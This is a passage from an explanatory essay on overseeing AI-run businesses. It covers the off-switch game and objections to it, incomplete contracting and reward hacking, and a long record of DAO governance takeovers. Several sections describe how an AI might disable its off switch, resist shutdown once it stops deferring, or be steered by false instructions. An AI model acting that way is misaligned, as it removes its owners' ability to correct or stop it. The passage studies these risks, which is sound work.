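An AI manager needs the consent of other companies besides its vendor. The shop's agent also logs in to the suppliers' ordering sites, and any of these could ban automated users, leaving the owner to place those orders by hand. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) points out that the terms of an online account usually specify who may use it but not whether that person must use it manually. A platform that decides this for itself exercises a residual control right over how the customer uses her own account.

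They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software use her account on her behalf. She must be able to revoke the permission, the software must act in her name, and it may do only what she could do herself. The right doesn't entitle anyone to scrape data or bypass security.

In their model, a user, an agent provider and a platform all invest before they bargain. If the platform may refuse the agent, the user and the provider can achieve nothing together without its consent, so they face the hold-up problem again, with the platform in the vendor's place. Suppose the user's protected right to delegate gives the two a fallback worth 60. Under the Shapley value, this protection gives them 10 more each and the platform 20 less. The user and the provider therefore have more reason to invest in making the agent work well on that platform.

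Platforms have legitimate reasons to refuse some agents, because automated users can overload a site, leak private data or make fraud harder to detect. In the model, the provider receives only a third of the benefit from reducing these risks, so it spends too little on safety if the user alone decides. Zhang and Xu therefore favor certified delegation, in which a platform would have to admit any agent that met verifiable standards, such as keeping audit logs and respecting traffic limits, but could refuse the rest. In their simulations this did better than giving either side full control, but they used illustrative parameters rather than estimates from real disputes.

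The right answer probably varies by type of account. Zhang and Xu contrast a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over shopping agents with one between the messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. A shopping agent mostly handles its user's own business, whereas an agent in a messaging account also reads messages from people who never agreed to that. The teapot shop's ordering accounts are closer to the shopping case. Certification would also leave some residual control with whoever writes and applies the standards, because those standards will have gaps too.

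### Instructions as an incomplete contract

The parties discussed so far have been people and companies with their own interests. An AI manager's interests, if that is the right word, come from its training and instructions, which also have gaps. Hadfield, whose later comparison between training and contracts is discussed above, developed this idea with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). The paper starts from the reward function, the rule that scores a learning system's behavior during training. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race.

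They argue that this kind of mistake is routine and largely unavoidable. Working out the right reward takes time and money even for cases that designers foresee, and there are some things nobody knows how to express in a reward, much as there are events no court could verify.

When a manager's decisions that the contract doesn't cover matter more than the owner's, the solution in the theory of the firm is to sell him the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the equivalent for an AI would be to give it the owner's true objective. Nobody can write that objective down in full, but designers could move toward it by rewarding a system for broader results. For example, software that labels photographs on a social network would have some reason to avoid deeply offensive labels if it were rewarded partly for keeping users and avoiding bad publicity.

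Adding more measurements can backfire, however. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may teach to the test and neglect skills that are harder to measure. The teapot shop's instructions have the same weakness, because the shop can easily check whether the agent answers customers within a day but will struggle to check whether the answers are good. An agent that works hard to answer on time may give worse answers.

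People cope with incomplete contracts because they don't rely on the contract alone. Suppose a worker earns money for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she will walk around the vase because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that law and custom supply implied terms in the worker's contract, and they conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also need to draw on such outside sources.

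A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients, who may then care very much. The system would have to work out what the people around it would consider acceptable, as a new employee does.

Today's language models are much better placed to do this than the robot in the example, because they have learned from a huge amount of human writing. An agent in the teapot shop could probably explain that a shop manager shouldn't normally commit the business for two years without asking the owner. But the worker with the boxes follows a norm partly because she expects to suffer if she breaks it. An AI manager has no wages to lose and perhaps no shame, so a norm can influence it only through its training and instructions.

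An agent that recognizes a gap in its contract could ask its owner what to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to ask might show how well its aims match its owner's, since a badly aligned system loses more when it is overruled. They add that the number of questions alone would be a poor signal, because the system could ask only when it expected the owner to agree.

### The off-switch game

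*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI would have a reason to ask a human before acting. A robot considering an action can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

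Suppose the shop's agent is such a robot and is considering the pottery's offer. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the deal being worth +100 to the owner and 0.4 to it being worth −100. Accepting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the owner knows which case is true and never makes a mistake, she will approve the deal when it is good and reject it when it is bad, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. The agent should therefore ask, even without a rule about obedience.

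Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A refusal is useful because the robot learns from it that the action would have been a mistake. A robot that is certain of its objective learns nothing from a refusal, so it has no reason to accept one it considers mistaken. It also has no reason to preserve a switch that goes off at random.

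People do make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability r in either case, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − r) × 100 − 0.4 × r × 100 = 60 − 100r.

This is more than 20 only while r is below 0.4. In this example, the agent should defer only if the owner is wrong less often than the agent would be if it always went ahead. The more confident the agent is, the harder this is to satisfy:

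| Probability that the deal is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a faultless owner | Error rate above which asking doesn't pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 20 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 99 | 0.01 |

The paper's own model of human error is more favorable to the human, because it assumes she errs mostly when little is at stake. Even so, a confident robot has little reason to defer to an unreliable human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

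Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that knows very little about what people want will defer readily, but it will also propose worse actions. In the paper's simulations, excess uncertainty reduced the robot's value to the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Running a shop involves many possible actions, so designers of AI managers would face a severe version of this trade-off.

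### Objections to the off-switch result

The result assumes that the agent asks only once and that nothing is lost by asking. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an AI learns a person's goals by working with her, and a corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) In the example above, the less confident agent should ask unless the loss from asking exceeds 40, but the agent that is 99% sure should stop asking once the loss exceeds 1. An owner might welcome this, since a manager that asks about every minor decision is of little use. Repeated asking causes a different problem. If the human rejects the first proposal and tells the agent to shut down with 99 rounds left, the agent may do better by staying on and proposing something else.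 Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down". They also observe that the agents that fail in their examples usually pause or act cautiously instead of carrying out the rejected action, so the failures may be mild.

The robot must also hear the answer correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that may book a hotel for a user named Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant should book without asking if it would mishear yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth adds that an agent may not value information if it gives special weight to the worst outcome or isn't certain that it will learn from evidence correctly. He also notes that nothing in the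 design of current AI models obviously makes them maximize expected utility. The game is therefore better evidence about what designers should aim for than about what today's AI managers will do.

For a manager, the most doubtful assumption may be that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it. In their example, a user wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely:

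| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The user and the AI do better, averaging 1.75, if the AI asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, because the worst result with legacy code is a small loss. The user therefore benefits when the AI sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational.

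Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer, while one that knows nothing beyond what the human knows can always defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can sometimes make the AI defer less. If one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. An owner could therefore regain control over decisions if her agent told her everything relevant and she had time to read it, but an owner with only formal authority tends to lack both the information and the time.

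The longest-running objection is that an AI may have no reason to defer to humans once it has finished learning what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if a robot has other ways to discover what the human wants, it may disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned this into a general criticism called "fully updated deference". Suppose that an AI's method of inferring human wishes is slightly wrong. The AI could refuse to shut down, collect all the evidence it wants, and then pursue its mistaken conclusion with no reason left to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the criticism and prints a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

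Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a badly wrong objective only if its designers had ruled out the right one from the start. He added that an AI whose objective was off by 0.1% would still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when more evidence isn't worth the trouble, which may be long before it is certain. He argued that the AI could foresee this and would therefore protect itself in advance. He also expected any learning rule people can currently state to end up far from what they value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong idea of human wishes that no one can correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human overrides are a cost to an agent whatever its goal. It accepts the off-switch result as an exception but repeats the warning about other sources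 of information.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how little it takes to produce such an error. In his example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign in the AI's reward function. In half of those cases, the AI does something that reduces the human's payoff by 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, while the human can gain at most 2. Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI sees no benefit in obeying it. Freedman and Gleave's post includes the reply that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others.

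Carey's preferred remedy is to make the AI obey a shutdown command whatever it believes, through one small component that engineers can check. In the example, this raises the expected value to 0.9. The remedy fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the command is available. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. A spending limit at the teapot shop's bank is a component of this kind. It works whether or not the agent has understood what the owner wants, but it fails if the agent can open an account at another bank.

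## The record of DAO exploits and takeovers

Since 2016, DAOs have depended on fixed rules like the bank's spending limit, and their losses show some of the ways such rules fail. Attackers have used a programming error, votes borrowed for a few seconds, misleading proposals and persistence. In 2026, several attackers bought enough votes to win, often in projects whose members had stopped monitoring them.

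### A flaw in the code

The first prominent DAO, called The DAO, was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. In May 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Members would vote on which projects to fund, and a member who disliked a decision could take her share of the money into a new, smaller fund.

When a member left The DAO, its program sent the member's money before reducing their balance. In June an attacker left using a receiving program that requested the same share again as soon as the money arrived. An attacker with a balance of 100 ether, for example, would receive 100, request it again while the record still showed 100, and receive another 100. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) put the loss at $50 million in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, and add that people had discussed other possible attacks on The DAO beforehand.

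The DAO's published terms gave its code precedence over any description of it, so the attacker could argue that the rules allowed the withdrawals. But the same rules kept the money in the new fund for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used this time to write a new version of Ethereum's own software, which moved the ether to a program from which The DAO's members could withdraw it. Most of the people who ran the network's computers switched to the new version in July. A minority refused, and their version of the ledger, which leaves the theft in place, still operates as Ethereum Classic.

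The DAO's members couldn't have done this under their own rules. The people who ran the network decided the outcome, although The DAO's rules gave them no role in its decisions. The freelancer with the administrator password in the teapot shop is in a similar position. But their power was much harder to use than a password, because most of a large community had to agree, and using it split that community in two.

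### Borrowed votes

Beanstalk issued a cryptocurrency that was meant to stay worth a dollar. Its rules included an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect immediately. On 17 April 2022 an attacker got that majority with a flash loan, which a blockchain program makes on the condition that the borrower repays it within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction is void, so the lender needs no collateral.

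Beanstalk's attacker borrowed about $1 billion, converted it into votes, passed a proposal that handed over the project's assets, and repaid the loan. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The attacker had filed the proposal a day earlier, so members could have read it, but they couldn't have foreseen the votes. Nobody could step in between the vote and the payment because both were in one transaction.

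Someone who buys voting tokens normally loses money if her vote ruins the organization, but someone who borrows them with a flash loan holds them for a few seconds and has no reason to care what they are worth the next day. Many DAOs now defend themselves with a delay between a proposal and the start of voting, since a flash loan can't last that long.

An attacker can use an ordinary loan to borrow tokens and vote with them. Feichtinger and colleagues describe alleged attempts in early 2022, both unsuccessful, to sway votes this way at MakerDAO and Compound, two large financial DAOs. They also describe Paladin Lending, a service that lets holders rent out their votes while keeping their tokens. A small holder might rent out her votes cheaply because they rarely change the result, even if she would be worse off when everyone does the same. When Feichtinger and colleagues examined Paladin,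 it had too few votes on offer for an attack to succeed with those alone.

### Proposals that hid their effect

In May 2023 an attacker took over the DAO that governs Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, by submitting a program for its members to approve. The proposal's description said that the program used the same logic as one they had already approved, but the program also contained a function that let its author delete it. After the proposal passed, the attacker deleted the program and put a different one at the same blockchain address. The DAO's approval applied to the address, so the new program had the same powers. It credited the attacker with 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 genuine ones.

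The attacker could then pass any proposal, and withdrew and sold some of the tokens that members had locked up to vote. The members couldn't outvote the attacker. They regained control within days only because the attacker submitted a proposal to cancel the extra votes, for reasons outsiders don't know for certain. Until then, the attacker held residual control of the DAO, although it still formally belonged to the members.

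Software can create the same problem in an ordinary business. If the teapot shop's owner approves a document called "supplier contract" in a folder the agent can edit, she has approved whatever the agent later puts there. To prevent this, she would need to approve a copy the agent can't change.

According to the security firm Neodyme, an attacker spent three months targeting Synthetify, an inactive DAO, first submitting spam proposals to see whether anybody reacted. In October 2023, a harmful proposal that looked like more spam passed with no opposition. Pahari and colleagues report that it transferred the treasury to the attacker.

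### A holder who kept trying

The lending platform Compound had a more ambiguous case in July 2024. A group led by a large holder known as Humpy proposed moving 499,000 COMP, Compound's governance token, from the treasury to an investment vault, where the group said the idle tokens would earn a return. OpenZeppelin's *Web3 Security Auditor's 2024 Rewind* calls the proposal an attack. It values the tokens at $25 million, or 5% of the supply, and notes that the proposers would also have gained the tokens' voting power. Turnout at Compound was usually 4–5% of the supply, so the vault alone would have had about as many votes as everyone who normally took part.

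Proposal 289 passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636 after two earlier versions had failed. The votes cast were about 13% of the token supply, so the opponents had turned out in unusual numbers and still lost. Humpy's group had broken no rule. It needed only one version to pass, so the other members had to defeat every one.

A two-day timelock delayed the transfer after the vote, and the two sides settled during that time. The group agreed to cancel the proposal, and a contributor to the DAO proposed paying 30% of the platform's reserves to holders who lock up their COMP. Grossman and Hart's theory predicts this kind of bargain, because a party that gains control of an asset can demand a share of what the asset earns, even if it never uses that control.

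Indexed Finance, which managed portfolios, had reached a smaller settlement in November 2023. By then hackers had already robbed it once and most of its users had left, but a program under the DAO's control still held various tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two attacks in one week. The first attacker bought voting tokens, submitted a proposal to take control, voted for it and sold them, all within ten hours. Users narrowly defeated the proposal after a founder called on them to vote against it.

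The remaining members then submitted a proposal that would have permanently locked everyone out of the tokens. A day later, a second attacker appeared with more votes than the members could match. But voting on the members' proposal had already started, so the attacker's new votes didn't count on it, and it would also take effect first. Since both sides now stood to get nothing, they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000.

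### BonkDAO

The largest purchased takeover of 2026 was at BonkDAO, which controlled a treasury of the cryptocurrency BONK. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) lists the settings that made it possible. Anybody with 100 million BONK, worth about $500, could submit a proposal. The quorum was 1% of the supply, or about 880 billion BONK. A proposal could pay money directly from the treasury without a countersignature, and no timelock delayed the payment.

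On 30 June somebody submitted a proposal called "Sowellian BonkDAO", which promised to rebuild the organization but also contained an instruction to send 4.426 trillion BONK, about 5% of the supply, to the submitter's wallet. The security firm Halborn calls this a hidden clause, but QuillAudits says it was visible from the first day. The listed actions support QuillAudits. Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous report from July, found only two, one to add metadata and one to make the transfer, so a member who opened the list could have seen where the money would go.

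On 4 and 5 July another wallet acquired 882 billion BONK, slightly more than the quorum, buying most of it on exchanges and borrowing the rest. The position cost about $4.4 million. When voting closed on 6 July, the count was 882.4 billion in favor and 0.7 billion against, and the attacker had cast about 99.9% of all votes. QuillAudits gives the turnout as 2.9%, but its vote counts add up to about 1% of the supply. The treasury paid out in the same transaction that closed the vote.

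BonkDAO put the loss at about $20 million and notified the police, according to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*. Rekt reported that the announcement came more than eight hours after the payment. The DAO could take no further action under its own rules. Two exchanges, Upbit and Kraken, paused deposits and withdrawals of BONK. The attacker sent $188,000 worth of BONK to an exchange and moved the rest into a shared wallet named "BONK 2.0", whose three keys Halborn links to the attacker. Nobody had recovered the money or faced charges when Rekt published its report.

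It is unclear whether the BonkDAO takeover was a theft. The attacker followed the published procedure, and members had six days to object. COIN360 quotes an adviser to another cryptocurrency company asking, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?" But the proposal's author described a transfer to himself as a reform, and Halborn and Rekt report that the proposal promised yes voters rewards that never arrived. BonkDAO's rules didn't say what a vote may be used for, so a court might have to supply the missing term.

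### When a takeover pays

An attacker who buys votes compares their cost with what the votes can take. Let q be the quorum as a share of the supply, S the number of tokens in existence, p the average price the attacker pays, R what the tokens bring when the attacker sells them again, and T the value of everything a successful proposal can take. A takeover pays when

q·S·p − R < T.

For BonkDAO, the votes cost q × S × p, or about 0.01 × 88 trillion × $0.000005 = $4.4 million. With T at $20 million, the attacker would have made a net gain of about $15.6 million even if the voting tokens had become worthless.

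COIN360 cites the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis as saying that the attacker was selling the BONK tokens. Rekt reports one sale of $5.3 million about an hour after the vote. This figure looks too high, because 882 billion BONK would have been worth only about $4 million at the price that made the treasury worth $20 million. But any resale reduces the cost of an attack.

Attackers also lose less on a failed attempt if they can resell their votes. Suppose an attacker pays $4.4 million for votes and can sell them for $4 million whether or not the attack succeeds. The attempt costs $0.4 million, so if success brings $20 million, it is worth making whenever the chance of success is above 2%.

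Feichtinger and colleagues state a similar condition but exclude the DAO's own token from the treasury's value, since its price is likely to fall after an attack. In the 26 DAOs they compared, the whole treasury was fairly often worth more than the votes that could oppose an attacker, but rarely once they excluded the DAO's own tokens. The BonkDAO case shows that this exclusion can understate the risk, because the attacker took BONK, the DAO's own token.

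It is more accurate to count a DAO's own tokens at the price they would fetch after the attack. Let t be the share of the supply in the treasury, and suppose that the price drops to a fraction f of what the attacker paid. The attacker can sell both the treasury's tokens and the voting tokens at the lower price, so the takeover pays when

(t + q)·f > q, or f > q/(t + q).

The condition doesn't depend on the token's supply or price. With a quorum of 1% and a treasury of 5%, f only has to exceed 1/6, so the takeover is profitable unless BONK loses more than 83% of its value. If the members expected the price to halve, they would need a quorum of at least 5% to make a takeover unprofitable. A higher token price wouldn't protect them, because it would raise the value of the treasury and the cost of the votes by the same proportion.

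This calculation leaves out two difficulties for the attacker. First, selling 5% of all BONK would push the price down, so f has to be the average price for the whole amount. The attacker's slow start at cashing out suggests that this matters. Second, reaching the quorum is enough only if few members vote against the proposal. BonkDAO had about 18,000 members, and if they had cast another 882 billion votes against it, the attacker would have needed to buy more. So q should be the quorum or the opposing vote, whichever is larger. A DAO whose members reliably vote therefore costs more to take over than its quorum suggests.

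### Cheap votes in abandoned projects

The condition is easiest to meet when the token has lost most of its value but the programs it controls still hold other people's money. This happened several times in 2026:

| Target | Month | Cost of the votes | Amount within reach | Reach per dollar spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonwell | March | about $1,800 | $1.08 million | $600 |
| BonkDAO | July | $4.4 million | about $20 million | $4.50 |
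| BarnBridge | July | unknown | at least $776,000 | unknown |
| Neutron | September | $20,199 | $9.5 million | $470 |

The figures for Moonwell, a lending platform, come from The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), which says that the proposal "threatened" the money. White, in *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year*, lists the same event among Moonwell's exploits as a $1 million governance attack. The two accounts leave it unclear whether the attacker got anything, but the attempt cost $1,800, which is less than the teapot shop's agent may spend on a single order.

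BarnBridge had ceased to operate, but nobody had switched off its voting system. On 15 July an attacker who had bought up its neglected token used a vote to replace some of its programs. Sandmark's *BarnBridge Becomes Second Dormant-DAO Takeover in a Month, BlockSec Warns* (2026) reports that the new programs took about $776,000 from the accounts of fifty users, rather than from a treasury. The programs could do this because the users had once given BarnBridge standing permission to move a dollar-backed cryptocurrency out of their accounts and had never revoked it. A security firm, Blockaid, had warned about the danger the day before the attack.

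In the takeover condition, T must therefore include everything the organization's programs are permitted to access, so a DAO with an empty treasury may still be worth taking over. The fifty users could have protected themselves by revoking the permissions, but they would have had to remember a service they no longer used. A customer who lets an AI-run shop charge her card each month faces a comparable risk after someone else gains control of the shop.

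The blockchain Neutron had gone into long-term maintenance in June. Toon's *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (2026) describes how, in September, an attacker spent $20,199 on Neutron's tokens and passed a proposal to take control of Astroport and Drop, two financial applications that ran on it. The proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover", but Toon doesn't report that an AI was involved. According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), the attacker registered the votes 12 minutes before voting closed, which left opponents almost no time to respond.

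A last-minute vote also gave an attacker control of the lending project Hifi Finance in October, and about $1 million of collateral moved afterward, according to the blockchain researcher quoted in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. Some DAOs have rules to guard against last-minute votes. Pahari and colleagues found that Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches quorum late, and that on the last day of voting Lido accepts only votes against a proposal.

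Neutron's attacker got away with only about a fifth of the $9.5 million. Neutron's operators paused their own chain, which trapped around $5 million. The attacker had already moved some of the rest to Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain. Its validators, the companies and individuals who run its computers, stopped the entire chain for about 24 hours. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, adds that they used the pause to move about 1.73 million ATOM, the chain's currency, from the attacker's wallet to one that a group of validator companies controls. (Earlier reports gave 1.2 million.)

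As in 2016, the people who ran the computers took money back from an attacker, although the programs had accepted every step the attacker took. They acted much faster this time, perhaps because fewer people had to agree. But everyone else who used Cosmos Hub lost access for a day, and a few companies then held the recovered money. Neutron's token holders had no say in either decision.

Outsiders can sometimes help block a proposal before it takes effect. The exchange Binance says that in August it detected a suspicious proposal targeting a $1.2 million treasury, with less than 48 hours left, and helped stop it (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). The monitoring company Hypernative (2026) describes a proposal at Reserve, much like BonkDAO's, that defenders flagged and defeated within 24 hours. Both accounts come from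 companies that have a reason to promote their own security work.

### Silence as consent

Term Finance is a lending business on Ethereum whose depositors put money into shared vaults. Specialist managers decide where to invest it. A manager's proposed change to a vault's settings went ahead unless the depositors vetoed it, so an attacker didn't need to win a vote. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, reconstructed from blockchain records how an attacker used this procedure in August to take about $8.5 million.

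On 17 August the attacker deposited half an ether, worth roughly $1,200, in a vault that held more than 2,800 ether. A few minutes later the attacker submitted a proposal with the same standard wording as every genuine one. The previous four proposals had all come from the same manager's address, but this one came from a program that was six minutes old. The address of the program that would collect the money appeared six times in the proposal's 17 instructions, but nobody vetoed the proposal in six days.

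Term had a second safeguard, a timelock of just over seven days. The proposal's first instruction set this delay to zero. The remaining instructions withdrew the vault's money from its investments and sent it to the attacker. All this happened 12 seconds after the voting window closed. About twenty minutes later, a second transaction took another $1.68 million from five dollar-denominated vaults, leaving about $4.36 million in them. The proposals behind this transaction had three dots for a title and no description.

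Early reports disagreed about whether the attacker had a majority. Sawinyh calculated that the half ether bought 0.017% of the main vault's shares. Rekt's *Term Labs* reports that the attacker held 90.7% of the vault's votes. Both figures can be right, because depositors had to convert their shares into votes, and QuillAudits notes that almost none had. Sawinyh argues that the attacker didn't need a majority, because a proposal passed unless somebody objected. He couldn't explain why the system accepted a proposal from a stranger. Lido and Frax accept such proposals only from designated insiders.

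About an hour and a half after the theft, Term's managers submitted a proposal to shut the vault down, but it had to go through the same waiting period as the attacker's proposal. Term later shut down the affected vaults and revoked the DAO's role in governing them, according to QuillAudits. Depositors thereby lost their veto, which had failed to protect them.

An owner who relies on a veto over her AI manager also has to read its proposals and check whether it can change the approval procedure. For example, a $2,000 spending limit is of little use if the manager can log in to the bank and raise it.

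### What the surveys add

Individual cases could give a distorted picture, since people write most about large or strange thefts. Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents on four blockchains and grouped the methods into bribery, control of tokens, exploitation of human habits, and flaws in code or protocols. Attackers used all four about equally often. Most of the incidents involved methods that exploit people and economic incentives, but professional audits concentrated on code. An auditor who checked only whether BonkDAO's program matched its specification would have found nothing wrong.

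Pahari and colleagues examined the rules of 48 large DAOs and similarly argue that an attacker can exploit the design of a voting system even if its code has no bugs, and that many of these DAOs still have weaknesses that recent attackers used elsewhere. Their sample probably understates the danger for small projects because it excludes DAOs that had held no vote in the previous six months, and neglected projects were the cheapest targets in 2026.

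The two surveys are evidence of how attacks work, but neither shows how likely a given DAO is to be attacked. Estimating that would require knowing how many comparable DAOs were not attacked. More than 800 DAOs use the same voting platform as BonkDAO, and most may have members who turn out to vote, or too little money to attract an attacker.

### Outsiders and insiders

Most of these attackers were outsiders who had to obtain votes, submit a proposal and wait for the result, and each step left a public record. An AI manager can skip these steps because its owner has already given it access to the money. Its cost in the takeover condition would be close to zero, so any treasury it could access would be worth taking.

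But the condition also assumes somebody who wants the money. An AI manager has no obvious use for it, and the behavior of human thieves is poor evidence of what a model's training will lead it to do. However, an outsider who could get the teapot shop's agent to follow false instructions would have the same reasons to act as BonkDAO's attacker, and wouldn't need to buy any votes.

The evidence about owners is more useful, because the owners of AI-run businesses are also people. BonkDAO's members had six days to read a list of two actions, and Term's depositors had the same time to notice a stranger's address. In both cases the information was public and they could object, but almost nobody did. An AI manager makes many more decisions than a DAO, so its owner would have more to read. The teapot shop's owner would also have more reason to read it, because the shop may be her whole income, while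 a typical BONK holder owned a tiny part of a treasury that had never paid them anything.

DAO attacks reveal less about discretion, because an attacker's proposal has to state, at least in code, what it will do, while a manager with discretion can decide later. The closest case to such a manager is Abracadabra, a project that issued a cryptocurrency meant to be worth a dollar. White's *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* reports that in June 2026 a vote with few participants gave "stewardship" of the project to a new group that promised to revitalize it. Within days, the project's treasury wallets sold about $500,000 worth of its currency. In July the project announced that it would publish a plan that week to restore the currency's value, but it never posted again. A week after the announcement, its wallets moved about $8.3 million without explanation, some of it to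 an exchange.

Nobody has shown that this was looting, as one commentator called it, and the group may have had a legitimate reason to move the money. The later proposal to close the project, on which two wallets voted, doesn't mention the $8.3 million. Earlier thefts had already left Abracadabra with large debts, so its failure alone doesn't show that the new group misused its position.

The members had voted on who would manage the project and left later decisions to that group, so they had no proposal to read and no chance to vote against the transfer before the $8.3 million moved. The owner of an AI-run business is in the same position whenever the AI manager can make a payment she hasn't separately approved.

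## What voting data show about owners who do not watch

BonkDAO's members may have been unusually inattentive, but voting records show similar neglect in ordinary DAO decisions. In a typical vote, most tokens go unvoted, and a handful of holders have enough votes to decide the result.

### How many tokens vote

Many DAOs let holders vote only with tokens they have registered. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 large DAOs, 36 of which require registration. On 1 September 2025, holders in those 36 had registered an average of 21% of the outstanding tokens, which exclude those in the treasury and those that staff or investors can't use yet. Only four DAOs had more than half their tokens registered, and two of those register tokens automatically.

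Turnout is lower still, because registered holders can skip a vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of research on AI agents and blockchains, cites a study in which participation averaged 6.3%. Older data give similar figures. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, collected the on-chain votes of four leading DAOs from 2020 to December 2022:

| DAO | Proposals | Average number of voters | Average share of all tokens cast |
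| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aave | 130 | 122 | 3.2% |
| Compound | 141 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Lido | 149 | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Uniswap | 29 | 773 | 4.6% |

Voters on a blockchain pay a fee, which may keep small holders away. Uniswap, a currency exchange, holds free polls before its binding votes, and Pahari and colleagues found that the polls draw more voters but far fewer tokens. Abolishing the fee would therefore probably bring in more voters without raising the share of tokens cast by much.

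Some unvoted tokens belong to people who can't easily vote. On average, commercial exchanges hold more than 10% of a DAO's outstanding tokens for their customers. When the exchange Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, it withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. But customers can usually move their tokens to their own wallets, so those who leave them on an exchange presumably don't value the vote very highly.

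### How few holders decide

In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest holders have more than half the voting power, according to Pahari and colleagues. Even fewer holders can decide a given vote, because many do not vote. Falk and colleagues found that the three or four largest voters could have decided almost every vote in their sample.

Insiders sometimes have enough votes to decide alone. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which the developers, administrators and other contributors had, on average, enough votes to do this in 7.54% of them, or about 66 DAOs. In the rest, insiders needed other people's votes.

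The concentration of votes also seems to depend on how much there is to read. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) followed 136 DAOs from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2022 and compared each DAO's busy quarters with its quiet ones. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, the number of active voters rose roughly in proportion to the number of proposals. Beyond that, doubling the proposals brought only about 50% more voters. In the median quarter, the three largest voters cast 89% of the votes.

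The slowdown may be worse than it looks, because Tchuente counts anyone who votes once in a quarter as active, and additional proposals can raise that count even if nobody reads more. But busy quarters may differ in other ways, such as a dispute, and Tchuente doesn't claim that workload alone causes the slowdown.

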